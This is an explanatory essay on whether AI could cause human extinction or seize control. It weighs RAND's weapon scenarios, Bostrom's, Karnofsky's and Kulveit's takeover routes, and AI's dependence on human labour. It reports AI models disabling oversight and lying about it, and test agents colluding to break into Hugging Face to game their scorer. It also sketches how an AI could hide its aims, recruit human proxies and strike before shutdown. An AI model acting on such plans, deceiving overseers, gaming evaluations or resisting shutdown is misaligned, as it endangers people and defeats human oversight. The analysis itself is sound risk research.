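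This finding is about extinction, and a nuclear war could be an enormous catastrophe without causing it. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on threats to human survival, points out in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the RAND report treats deception and unauthorised control as serious risks. On its reading, the only reason the RAND team did not call them existential is that a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. The risk also depends on how governments use AI. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) write in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* that the US Department of War is integrating AI rapidly. They think AI could improve detection and decisions in a crisis, but could also make weapons more sophisticated or destabilising.

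### Disease

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. But the RAND team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone infected, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly.

Combining diseases would not necessarily kill everyone. If three diseases each killed 99% of people, independently, one person in a million would survive all three, or about 8,000 people. In reality, far more might survive, because a community that let nobody in could escape all three diseases.

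Isolation has protected people from a pandemic before. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa quarantined arriving ships and recorded no deaths from the disease, while neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. To cause extinction with an epidemic, an attacker would have to infect isolated communities anyway or kill them in some other way.

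Evolution might help the survivors too. A disease that kills its hosts quickly often has less time to spread, which tends to limit the spread of the deadliest natural diseases. A designed pathogen could be an exception at first, but it would begin to evolve as soon as it spread. The team could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, and did not rule it out.

### Greenhouse gases

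Vermeer thinks people could survive ordinary global warming, even if they had to move to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth where people could live.

According to The Sociable, the RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". This result is easy to miss in summaries that stress how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone. However, the team was unsure what AI would contribute. A group of people could in principle make the gases without it, so the scenario is stronger evidence that existing industry could cause extinction than that AI makes this likely.

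A hundred factories, each making a million tonnes a year, would take three years to make 300 million tonnes. They would also need workers, power, raw materials and storage. In 2018, scientists reported an unexplained rise in emissions of a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. The rise was only about 10,000 tonnes a year, or one 30,000th of the amount in this example. But it had begun about five years before that report, so this kind of monitoring can be slow.

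The scenario assumes that an AI would store the gases secretly and then release them. Instruments that sample the air could not detect gas still in storage, but suppliers, inspectors and factory workers would have many chances to notice something. After the release, the planet would take years to heat up because the oceans absorb so much heat. People could try to cool it by reflecting sunlight, but they would have to keep doing so for as long as the gases lasted.

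### Using several weapons together

An attacker could combine these methods. The RAND team suggested that a pathogen might not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors lived. Even if some people survived both, their small numbers and the collapse of society would make them more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

The survival estimates for a single weapon may therefore be too optimistic for a combined attack. But an AI would have to gain control of each weapon, and every extra one would give people another chance to detect the plan. The weapons would also complement each other imperfectly, because many survivors of an epidemic would be in small, remote communities, where a nuclear warhead would kill few people.

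None of the three methods is a button for an AI, as the table shows.

| | All nuclear warheads | Engineered epidemic | Powerful greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in place? | Partly; many are in storage | No | No |
| Works at once? | Explosions do; famine takes months or years | No; weeks or months | No; years |
| Needs no one else's help? | No | No | No |
| Impossible to stop after it starts? | Nobody can call missiles back | Isolation and treatment can slow it | Very hard to reverse |
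| Could kill everyone, according to RAND? | Probably not | Possibly | Yes, in principle |

Of the three, nuclear weapons come closest to working at the push of a button, but they are the least likely to kill everyone. The gases could most clearly kill everyone, but making them would take years and a large industry. An epidemic falls between the two, and whether it killed everyone would depend mostly on whether the attacker could reach the last survivors.

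### What an AI would need

The RAND team identified four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction, and concluded that it would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to get people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without people.

The team included the aim because they thought none of their scenarios could cause extinction by accident. This is convincing for those scenarios, since nobody would make hundreds of millions of tonnes of dangerous gas or hunt down remote survivors by mistake. But an AI could also kill everyone as a side effect, for example by expanding its factories until their waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable. An AI with that much industry would already control the planet, however, so this example does not show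 how it could kill everyone at the outset.

People might also give an AI the aim of killing everyone, or it might acquire harmful goals that nobody intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers both possibilities, along with several of the abilities on RAND's list. It drew on advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

Which physical systems an AI can control depends largely on what people connect it to. Bengio and colleagues distinguish how important those systems are, how the AI can reach them and what it is permitted to do. An AI that runs part of a power grid could do far more damage than an equally capable one that answers customers' questions. An AI might also break into systems it has no permission to use, but hacking a chemical company's computers would not supply the raw materials or make the workers follow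 strange orders.

There is already some evidence that AI can deceive people. In one laboratory test, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. Leading models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so tests may not reveal how they would behave elsewhere. The deceptions in the laboratory test were brief and researchers discovered them, whereas an AI that wanted to use the gases would have to deceive governments and thousands of workers for years.

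In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not yet work alone long enough to cause a lasting loss of control. They also found that models could not reliably complete all the steps needed to copy themselves in the real world, such as passing identity checks to rent computers. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic announced that summer make these limits look less secure, but they did not show that an AI could run a weapons programme.

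An AI would depend on workers to make and move the weapon, but as the attack succeeded, it would lose the workers who kept its power stations and data centres running. The RAND team thought an extreme pandemic would almost certainly shut down the infrastructure that AI now depends on, probably before the AI could reach the last isolated communities.

### Objections to the RAND study

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that the study gives no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three threats that people already know about. In its view, the team tried to predict the plans of something much smarter than they are. The objection is a good reason not to treat the study as proof that AI could never cause extinction. It does not weaken the finding about greenhouse gases, because an attacker with other options could still use these gases.

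Another objection concerns robots. The RAND report says the physical work of a biological attack would require either human help or "generally capable" robots. The Observatory thinks such robots may not be far off, and adds that an AI could hire or persuade people. The point about people is less of a disagreement than it seems, since the RAND team allowed for human help. One reader of the Observatory's article, who was otherwise critical of it, thought existing drones might be good enough.

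Better robots would make it easier to start an epidemic without human help. They would help less in the final stage, when machines with no people to repair or recharge them would have to find and kill scattered survivors. For that, an AI would need robots that could maintain one another and enough working industry to make spare parts. Expecting such robots within a few years would be a reason to give the epidemic scenario more weight than the RAND team did.

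The Observatory's main complaint is that an AI could take control while killing at most a small fraction of humanity, and could cause extinction later. The RAND study did not examine this possibility.

### What the evidence from 2026 changes

Most of the new evidence concerns biology. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting laboratory work on viruses. AI agents can also operate some laboratory equipment. Researchers have used a biological AI model to design a substantially altered virus, although it infects bacteria, not people. Only 3% of 375 AI tools for biology in one survey had any safeguards against misuse.

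Evidence is mixed on how much AI helps an attacker. Early trials found that AI gave little or no more help than the internet alone, but a later trial found that it helped substantially with tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon. The tasks were harmless substitutes, because researchers cannot lawfully or safely ask volunteers to make real weapons. An attacker would still have to obtain equipment and restricted materials and carry out difficult procedures. Many of the trials were small, and the models they tested soon became outdated.

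Other assessments put the risk higher. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that people with modest scientific backgrounds made significantly stronger plans for acquiring these weapons when they had access to a leading AI model. But someone with a good plan would still have to carry it out, and a weapon that could kill thousands or even millions of people would still fall far short of killing everyone.

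Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on biological safeguards in August 2026, said that AI was advancing very fast in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the report recommends nine measures, including limiting access to the riskiest biological data, making dangerous materials harder to obtain and watching for signs of misuse. Good preparation for epidemics could also deter attackers, who would have less to gain if people could contain an outbreak. Restricting data also hinders medical researchers, who use much of the same information.

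The same week, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. The company warned that such abilities could also help people develop biological weapons, and it does not make these abilities generally available in its most capable model.

These findings should raise the estimated chance of a catastrophic epidemic more than that of extinction, because they mostly concern designing and producing a pathogen, while the RAND team saw isolated communities as the main obstacle to extinction. The evidence is also mostly about people using AI, not AI acting alone. A human attacker could do the laboratory work without robots, but few people would want to kill everyone, including themselves.

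A disaster could also begin without an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises that RAND ran with 119 participants, including senior US officials and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus that causes a global pandemic, and several countries and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether AI merely makes existing biological threats worse or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

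Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This would help with an accident as well as an attack, and it could matter most to the isolated communities with the best chance of surviving. American Samoa protected itself in 1918 because its governor heard about the epidemic before it arrived.

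## Could an AI take control without a weapon that kills everyone?

The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection to the RAND study is that an AI could take control first and kill everyone later. The Observatory bases this on the behavior of conquerors, who rarely kill everyone in a territory they want. They show that they are stronger, destroy enough of the other side's ability to resist, and rule whoever is left.

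The Observatory's example is the German air raid on Rotterdam on 14 May 1940. The raid killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in 7,800 of the Netherlands' about 9 million inhabitants, and the Dutch commander surrendered the same evening.

The percentage is correct, but the Dutch surrendered mostly for other reasons. A German army had invaded four days earlier and already held much of the country, and the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht next. Britain shows how much the army mattered. Between September 1940 and May 1941, German bombing killed about 43,000 British civilians, or 0.09% of the population. That was seven times the Rotterdam proportion, but no German army had crossed the Channel, and Britain fought on. Japan surrendered in 1945 before anyone invaded its main islands, but by then the war had killed about 4% of its people and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it.

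How many people an attacker has to kill depends on whether the survivors believe that worse will follow and that they cannot prevent it. An AI with no army would have to convince them of this some other way, perhaps by cutting off a city's electricity and showing that it could do the same elsewhere.

The Dutch case is better evidence for what can happen after a conquest. Control of the country allowed the occupiers to murder more than 100,000 Jews from the Netherlands, using Dutch population records and trains. That was far more people than they had killed to conquer it. The occupation was not an irreversible takeover, because Allied armies ended it in 1945. If an AI took over the whole world, no outside army would be left to do that. But the AI would first have to defeat or win over every major power, which is much harder than defeating one small country.

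An AI would start without an army, unlike Germany when it bombed Rotterdam. Nick Bostrom, Holden Karnofsky, and Jan Kulveit and his colleagues have each described a different way AI could still come to control people.

### A decisive lead built in secret

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes an AI that becomes good at designing AI and uses this skill to improve itself until it is far ahead of people in planning, persuasion, hacking, technological research and making money. It hides its aims while it prepares, and acts openly only once it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate everyone else.

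A lead in technology does not always give this kind of advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for 49 months, from its first test in July 1945 to the Soviet Union's in August 1949, and it did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders had to think about voters, allies and the burden of another war. Bostrom argues that an AI might have fewer reasons to hold back, since it could be less averse to risk and would have no internal opposition to satisfy.

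The value of a lead also depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose one AI is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI's research ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival, but if it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Bostrom therefore thought a decisive advantage more likely if progress became very fast.

There are signs that AI progress has sped up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. But he described an industry-wide speedup, and if several companies speed up together, none necessarily pulls ahead. A system with 64 times its rival's research ability also would not have 64 times as many factories or soldiers.

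In Bostrom's main version, the AI secretly develops a new weapon, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, and puts it in place before anyone knows there is a conflict. While it works in secret, it needs laboratories, materials and probably human help. If it succeeded, it could attack almost at the push of a button, so this route depends heavily on how hard such weapons are to invent and hide. Bostrom also considered an AI that manipulated politics and markets or hacked into existing weapons. That AI would not have to invent a weapon, but he expected this route to take longer.

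### Hundreds of millions of AI workers

Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that a takeover would not require superintelligence. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates of the computing power that might be needed to train the first AI with roughly human abilities, Karnofsky calculated that the same computers could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He thought so many AIs with human skills would be a serious problem if they all wanted to disempower humanity, even if none was a genius.

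The copies would have no bodies, so they would need people at first. Karnofsky suggests they could win allies through deception, threats or money, or by honestly promising to treat them well after the takeover. The allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names, giving the AIs a base that legally belonged to people and that the authorities might not recognise as a threat. From there, the AIs could gradually acquire equipment, including weapons.

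Roman Yampolskiy gave Gizmodo a similar account of how an AI might pay for all this. It could trade shares, play poker or write for money, use cryptocurrency to pay people secretly, and rent more computing power from cloud companies. With enough money, it could recruit an "army of human workers".

Rulers have built armies this way before. The East India Company, a British trading firm, conquered much of India mostly with Indian soldiers, whom it paid from trade and later from Indian taxes. By 1857 its Indian soldiers outnumbered its European troops by more than five to one. Many of them rebelled that year, and in 1858 the British government took over the company's territories. Hired people can give a small group control over a very large population, but they can also stop obeying it. An AI would be most vulnerable to this early on, when it had nobody else to rely on.

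In Karnofsky's account, the AIs need computers from the start, money and cooperative people soon afterwards, and property and machines later. They need weapons only if they have to fight. People would have a chance to notice at each stage, though much of what they would see, such as a company leasing a warehouse, would look like ordinary business.

### Losing influence one step at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI planning it. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Ideas spread only if people repeat them. If AI took over most of these roles, the institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want.

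The changes could also reinforce one another. A company that replaced its staff with AI might make more money and spend some of it lobbying for rules that favour more automation. AI-written media could make those rules popular. A government that raised most of its money from automated companies would have less to fear from a general strike. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison, since rulers who don't need to tax their people often feel less pressure to listen to them.

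If machines replaced police officers, judges and soldiers, people would still own the companies and have the vote, but they could not enforce the laws protecting those rights without the machines' cooperation. A ruler who wanted to cancel an election would also no longer have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. Retired people remain politically powerful while doing little paid work, but the police officers, judges and soldiers who enforce their rights have parents and expect to grow old themselves.

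On this route, people would let AI systems run factories, power stations and perhaps armies because the systems did the work better or more cheaply. The systems would need no weapon or secret base at the start. They would gain the physical means of control last, and legally, perhaps over decades, as in the slow economic takeover that Hanson described.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would keep people from stopping the process even after they saw where it was leading. A company or country that kept people in charge might fall behind those that did not, so each would have a reason to continue even if all of them would rather stop. This is plausible where AI does better work than people and rivals can copy it freely, but governments sometimes limit competition when they think the stakes are high enough. Most, for example, have agreed not to develop biological weapons.

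### Must people hand over the power?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can become more capable without becoming more powerful, because people decide what it may do. A system would have to prove reliable on smaller jobs before anyone would put it in charge of something important, and one that followed instructions in an absurdly literal way would fail at those jobs. They also favour safeguards that engineers already use, such as giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring what it does, and building in ways to shut it down.

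This is a good argument against an AI that is merely badly designed, but it works less well against one that understands the situation, because that AI could do the small jobs perfectly until someone trusted it with a large one. It also doesn't mean that people will keep refusing to hand over power. For example, an army that expects its enemy to use autonomous weapons may adopt them before it is sure they are reliable.

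The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a more physical version of the case. He accepts that intelligence would help anyone trying to take over the world, but points out that a rogue AI would start without control of manpower, infrastructure or natural resources. To test Karnofsky's account, he asked how an AI would build an army if it had a trillion dollars and about a million virtual workers, as many as a large corporation employs.

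In most rich countries, an AI would need a permit to build a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and know what the factory was for. The AI would have to recruit thousands of skilled workers, some of whom would realise they were making killer robots and tell the authorities. A deserted Pacific island would have fewer officials, but it would need a port and an airport before anyone could start on the factory, and governments would notice the shipments. Small workshops scattered around the world would be easier to hide. They could make guns, but Lee thinks a global war would also require large weapons that they could not produce.

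Lee's argument makes a secret robot army hard to believe in, but it is weaker if the factory operates openly. Companies already build drones and other military machines with permits and government contracts. An AI that managed such a company, or wrote the software for its products, would not need a secret factory on an island. An AI also would not have to build an army if it could influence the people who command existing ones. Officers can check strange orders in person, but only while people still give the orders.

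In his conclusion, Lee agrees that people will be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turns against them. He thinks the best protection is to keep AI away from weapons and vital infrastructure, though he admits that people may lack the foresight and discipline to do so. His disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is therefore fairly small. Lee thinks people can keep physical power if they try, and Kulveit and colleagues explain why people may not try hard enough.

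### Agents that took access without permission

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of their hacking ability, with some safety filters turned off, and intended each to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 then joined the attack.

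METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They formed teams and divided up the work. One agent coordinated the others, sending them hundreds of assignments, and they often passed parts of the work on. Some agents ran experiments that put their own results at risk to learn something useful to the group. Agents recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks but joined in anyway.

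They wanted to fool the program that scored their test, not to take over the world. OpenAI had accidentally given many of them impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked. They already had a simple way to cheat but believed the program would catch them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check they were worried about, so the simple cheat would have worked.

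Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long records, so some details may be wrong. The main facts are still good evidence for one part of Karnofsky's account, that large numbers of AIs can organise themselves around a shared aim that no person gave them. The same facts are evidence against the idea that AI can reach only what people deliberately give it access to. But the agents ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, and activity fell sharply after many of their runs ended on 12 July.

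Franzen (2026) makes a common case for optimism in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*: if one AI threatened humanity, people could fight back with comparably powerful AIs on their side. This would help a great deal if those AIs were reliable. But in the July incident, hundreds of the agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart began to cooperate as soon as they found one another. Most of the agents in the test never joined them, though many may not have known there was anything to join.

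In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a more controlled test. It had built a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and had not deliberately left a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models took control of the company's research systems in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

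*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168. The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network's setup gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services. Perhaps most important, no person or AI was responding to signs of an intruder. Fifteen hours is a long time to stay unnoticed on a network that someone competent is monitoring, but many organisations have nobody monitoring theirs.

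Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which models had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top tier, which Irregular calls "Elite".

### Could AI take over the internet?

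Amodei's September 2026 essay made a more conditional claim than the news reports after the Hugging Face attack, which said he had predicted an AI takeover of the internet within a year. He imagined a swarm of agents as badly aligned as those in July but more capable. He worried that within six months to a year, or by about March to September 2027, it might be able to seize control of "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely.

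He estimated that this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and he expected the possible damage to grow if AI became more powerful without better safeguards. He did not say that it would probably happen, or that it would give AI control over humanity. Causing even $500 billion in damage would be an extraordinary crime, but that is less than half of 1% of what the world economy produces in a year, and humans would still be far from losing control.

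*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that security specialists disagreed about how realistic even this was. Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, thought that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, because they could affect the whole world by breaking into only a few widely used software suppliers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify called a takeover of the entire internet nearly impossible, because the internet consists of many separate networks that use different technologies. She thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. The two views are compatible, because an attacker can do enormous damage without controlling the whole internet.

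Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, raised the problem of cost. An ordinary botnet costs little to run because each hijacked device runs a simple program. A swarm of AI agents needs a capable model and a lot of computing power. If it uses a commercial model, the company can notice and cut it off. If it uses a model that anyone can download, somebody still has to pay for the computers. Lee called these limits "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

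In AISI's test, GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 for 15.4 hours, or about $11 an hour. At that rate, 100,000 such agents working around the clock would cost roughly $10 billion a year. The swarm would have to earn that money or steal the computing power. Most hijacked devices, such as home routers and phones, couldn't run a leading model. The agents would need powerful chips in data centres, whose owners would probably notice that someone else was using them. These limits will weaken as prices fall and smaller models improve, and they already matter less inside an AI company, where the July agents ran at OpenAI's expense.

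### From computers to the physical world

An AI with extensive access to other people's computers could read private messages, steal money, forge instructions and blackmail officials, which would give it the resources that Karnofsky's AIs would need to recruit people. It could also interfere with machines. In about 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, even though the plant's control systems had no direct connection to the internet.

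Wrecking a machine is much easier than putting it to a new use. The attackers could break the centrifuges, but to get enriched uranium from the plant they would have needed its staff to load the material, collect the product and hand it over.

Some workers already take instructions from software. Warehouse employees pack the items listed on a screen, and delivery drivers follow the route on their phones. An AI that controlled these systems could move ordinary goods around the world without persuading anyone. It would have more trouble with unusual requests, because people tend to question them. It would also need someone at the destination to assemble a weapon from ordinary parcels.

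People can regain control of some machines by operating them by hand. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine by opening switches at dozens of substations. The operators could not close the switches from their computers, so engineers drove to the substations and closed them by hand, restoring power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the company still employed people who knew how to use them.

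## How long would an AI need people to keep it running?

AI runs on electricity, the service the Ukrainian engineers restored by closing switches by hand. If an AI killed everyone today, power stations would run out of fuel or shut down, nobody would repair the lines, and the AI would soon stop running. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, raises this objection to Yudkowsky's scenario of everyone falling dead in the same second. For the same reason, RAND's researchers included the ability to keep running without people among the requirements for extinction.

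The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals, which it could not pursue once it stopped running. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without such goals might not care about surviving, but thinks it would also have less reason to seek power. Even an AI with long-term goals would have a reason to spare people only until machines could keep it running without them.

### Where AI needs human hands

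Machines already do much of the work at every stage, but people handle the repairs and the exceptions.

| Stage | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Mines | Dig, crush and haul rock | Repair the machines and deal with surprises |
| Chip plants | Carry silicon wafers between machines and print circuits on them | Install, adjust and repair the machines |
| Data centres | Move work away from failed chips | Replace parts and maintain the cooling |
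| Power stations and grids | Adjust output second by second | Supply fuel, overhaul turbines and mend lines after storms |

Some steps in the chip supply chain depend heavily on a single company or place. Much of the purest quartz, which manufacturers use to make crucibles for melting silicon, comes from mines near one town in North Carolina. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips that need them. An AI that controlled a single country would therefore still depend on several others.

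Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' heads. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion between Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that companies will probably have trained AI to do these jobs, because automating them is profitable. That reply applies only to an AI that has already spent years working in chip plants. A very capable AI might also do an unfamiliar job badly at first and improve by trial and error, but it would still need a plant to practise in, with power, materials and spare parts.

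### How long would the existing equipment last?

Electricity would fail first. Coal and gas plants need fuel, and a data centre's backup generators usually have enough diesel for only a day or two. The International Energy Agency notes in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the load in an AI data centre can repeatedly swing by more than half its capacity within a second, so even a working power station could fail to supply it reliably without batteries or similar equipment. Many developers now plan their own gas-fired plants because grid connections are slow, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). A data centre with its own plant would depend less on the grid but would still need a gas supply and mechanics.

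Chips would last longer, about five to seven years according to AI Impacts, before the AI needed new ones. One reader complained that the argument leaves out partial solutions that would be obvious from the AI's point of view, such as stockpiling chips or shrinking to a size that needed fewer of them.

If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, half would be left after six or seven years, and a thousandth after about 66. A fleet that began with a million advanced chips would then have 1,000, which might draw 1.5 megawatts, including cooling. A solar farm of 10 to 15 hectares could supply this on average, with batteries for the night. An AI could prepare such a site in advance, but old chips would probably fail at a higher rate than a tenth a year, and something would have to replace the batteries and fans.

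An AI would not have to keep the whole grid running either. The IEA expects data centres to use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. But keeping a small part of the grid running would only give the AI more time. It would still need robots to rebuild mines, factories and chip plants before its stocks ran out.

### Expansion is slow even with people's help

An AI could try to build everything it needed while people were still alive to help. But companies are finding it slow to expand AI infrastructure, even with willing workers and large budgets. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expected this spending to rise by 75% in 2026. The IEA also expected a shortage of the fast memory used with AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

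The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also lists bottlenecks in gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit. Rystad Energy's *Demand surges, supply strains* (2026) reports that turbine makers are fully booked for three years and that transformers can take more than 160 weeks to arrive. Connecting to the grid takes five to seven years in some important markets.

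In November 2026 the IEA still expected data centres to double their electricity use to about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. It also warned in its annual outlook that the expansion was straining grids and disrupting equipment supply chains (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*).

An AI that already ruled a country could avoid some of these delays. It could skip permits, settle disputes about who should pay for a new power line, and take a transformer from a town instead of waiting for a new one. The bottlenecks have also not stopped AI data centres from growing very fast. The capacity of the most advanced ones, which the IEA tracks by satellite, more than tripled in 18 months. However, these data centres could draw equipment and workers from a much larger economy, while an AI without people would have to make that equipment too.

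### When could AI do without people?

Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and their supporting machinery that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. This is a stricter test than surviving in a refuge, since the AIs would eventually have to find new materials and invent new technology. In January 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and probably would within ten.

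Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. He points to Starship, a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere when he visited it six years earlier. The robots worked and the company has grown, but its robots are still far from common. Lee suspects that maintenance costs and low profits held them back.

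Lee also doubts that today's humanoid robots have good enough bodies. Human hands can feel how hard to grip something, and they heal after a cut. A robot may need frequent repairs and run for only an hour or two on a battery. Cotra thinks the larger problem is that the robots aren't intelligent enough. If she is right, better AI could suddenly make thousands of existing robots much more useful. But if Lee is right, companies will also have to improve the hands, motors and batteries, and each new design will take time to test.

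The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories in 2024, but most are arms that stay in one place and repeat a few tasks. Humanoid robots could use equipment designed for people, but Cotra roughly estimates that only 10,000 are made a year.

### How fast could robots multiply?

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages of growth. At first, AI directs human workers, which they think could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the robots and their factories could double in number about once a year. In the last stage, nanotechnology might allow machines to copy themselves within days or weeks, although this depends on uncertain research into building with single atoms.

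Economic statistics give a similar figure for the second stage. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, concludes from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Binder uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, to estimate how quickly industry could reproduce itself if labour were free. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Binder said the result holds even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

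Growth could be so fast because factories can build more factories. Suppose factories worth $100 million produce $80 million worth of new factories each year, after replacing worn-out equipment. If the new factories do the same, the total grows by 80% a year and doubles in about 14 months. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume most of what it produces and the number of workers rises slowly. Robots would remove the shortage of workers only once they could do every job the factories and their suppliers required.

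Suppose AI needed 20 million workers and there were 20,000 capable humanoid robots. Twenty million is a fairly low figure, since Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. To match it, the number of robots would have to grow by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024). That would take five years if the number doubled every six months, ten years if it doubled every year, and twenty if it doubled every two years.

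Robots could also work longer hours than people. If each one worked 120 hours a week, it could replace three people who worked 40, and AI would need fewer than 7 million robots. If the number of robots doubled every year, AI would have enough about a year and a half sooner. Poor reliability could easily cancel the gain. If every robot needed a factory repair after a week, 20 million robots would need about a billion repairs a year, more than ten times the roughly 90 million motor vehicles the world makes annually.

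Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about when this growth will start. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. If the number doubled every year from 10,000, it would reach 100 million in just over 13 years and a billion in just under 17. Lee's estimate fits Binder's doubling time quite well, but Lee doesn't think anyone has built the right prototype yet.

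*AI 2027* assumes the robot economy starts much sooner. In its darker ending, the AI helps governments build huge zones of automated factories, and kills people only after it no longer needs them. A new forecasting model from the same team, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding about three years later than the team's earlier model had. This delayed the likely start of a robot economy, but it was not evidence that factories would multiply more slowly once it started.

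### Would dependence keep people safe?

An AI that still needed people could wait until it no longer did. AI Impacts argues that it would first have to test whether it could run a power grid and make chips by itself, and that people would notice such tests more easily than deception. But Cotra expects AI companies, chip plants and equipment makers to race to automate their work to save time and money. The AI could then practise every step openly, on its owners' orders, without arousing suspicion.

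Waiting is also risky for the AI, because people might shut it down or replace it. Suppose it thought it had a 5% chance of surviving until the robots were ready, and a 10% chance of surviving if it attacked immediately. If it cared only about surviving, it would attack, even though it probably wouldn't survive that either. An AI's dependence on people is therefore less reassuring when it expects to be shut down or replaced while it waits.

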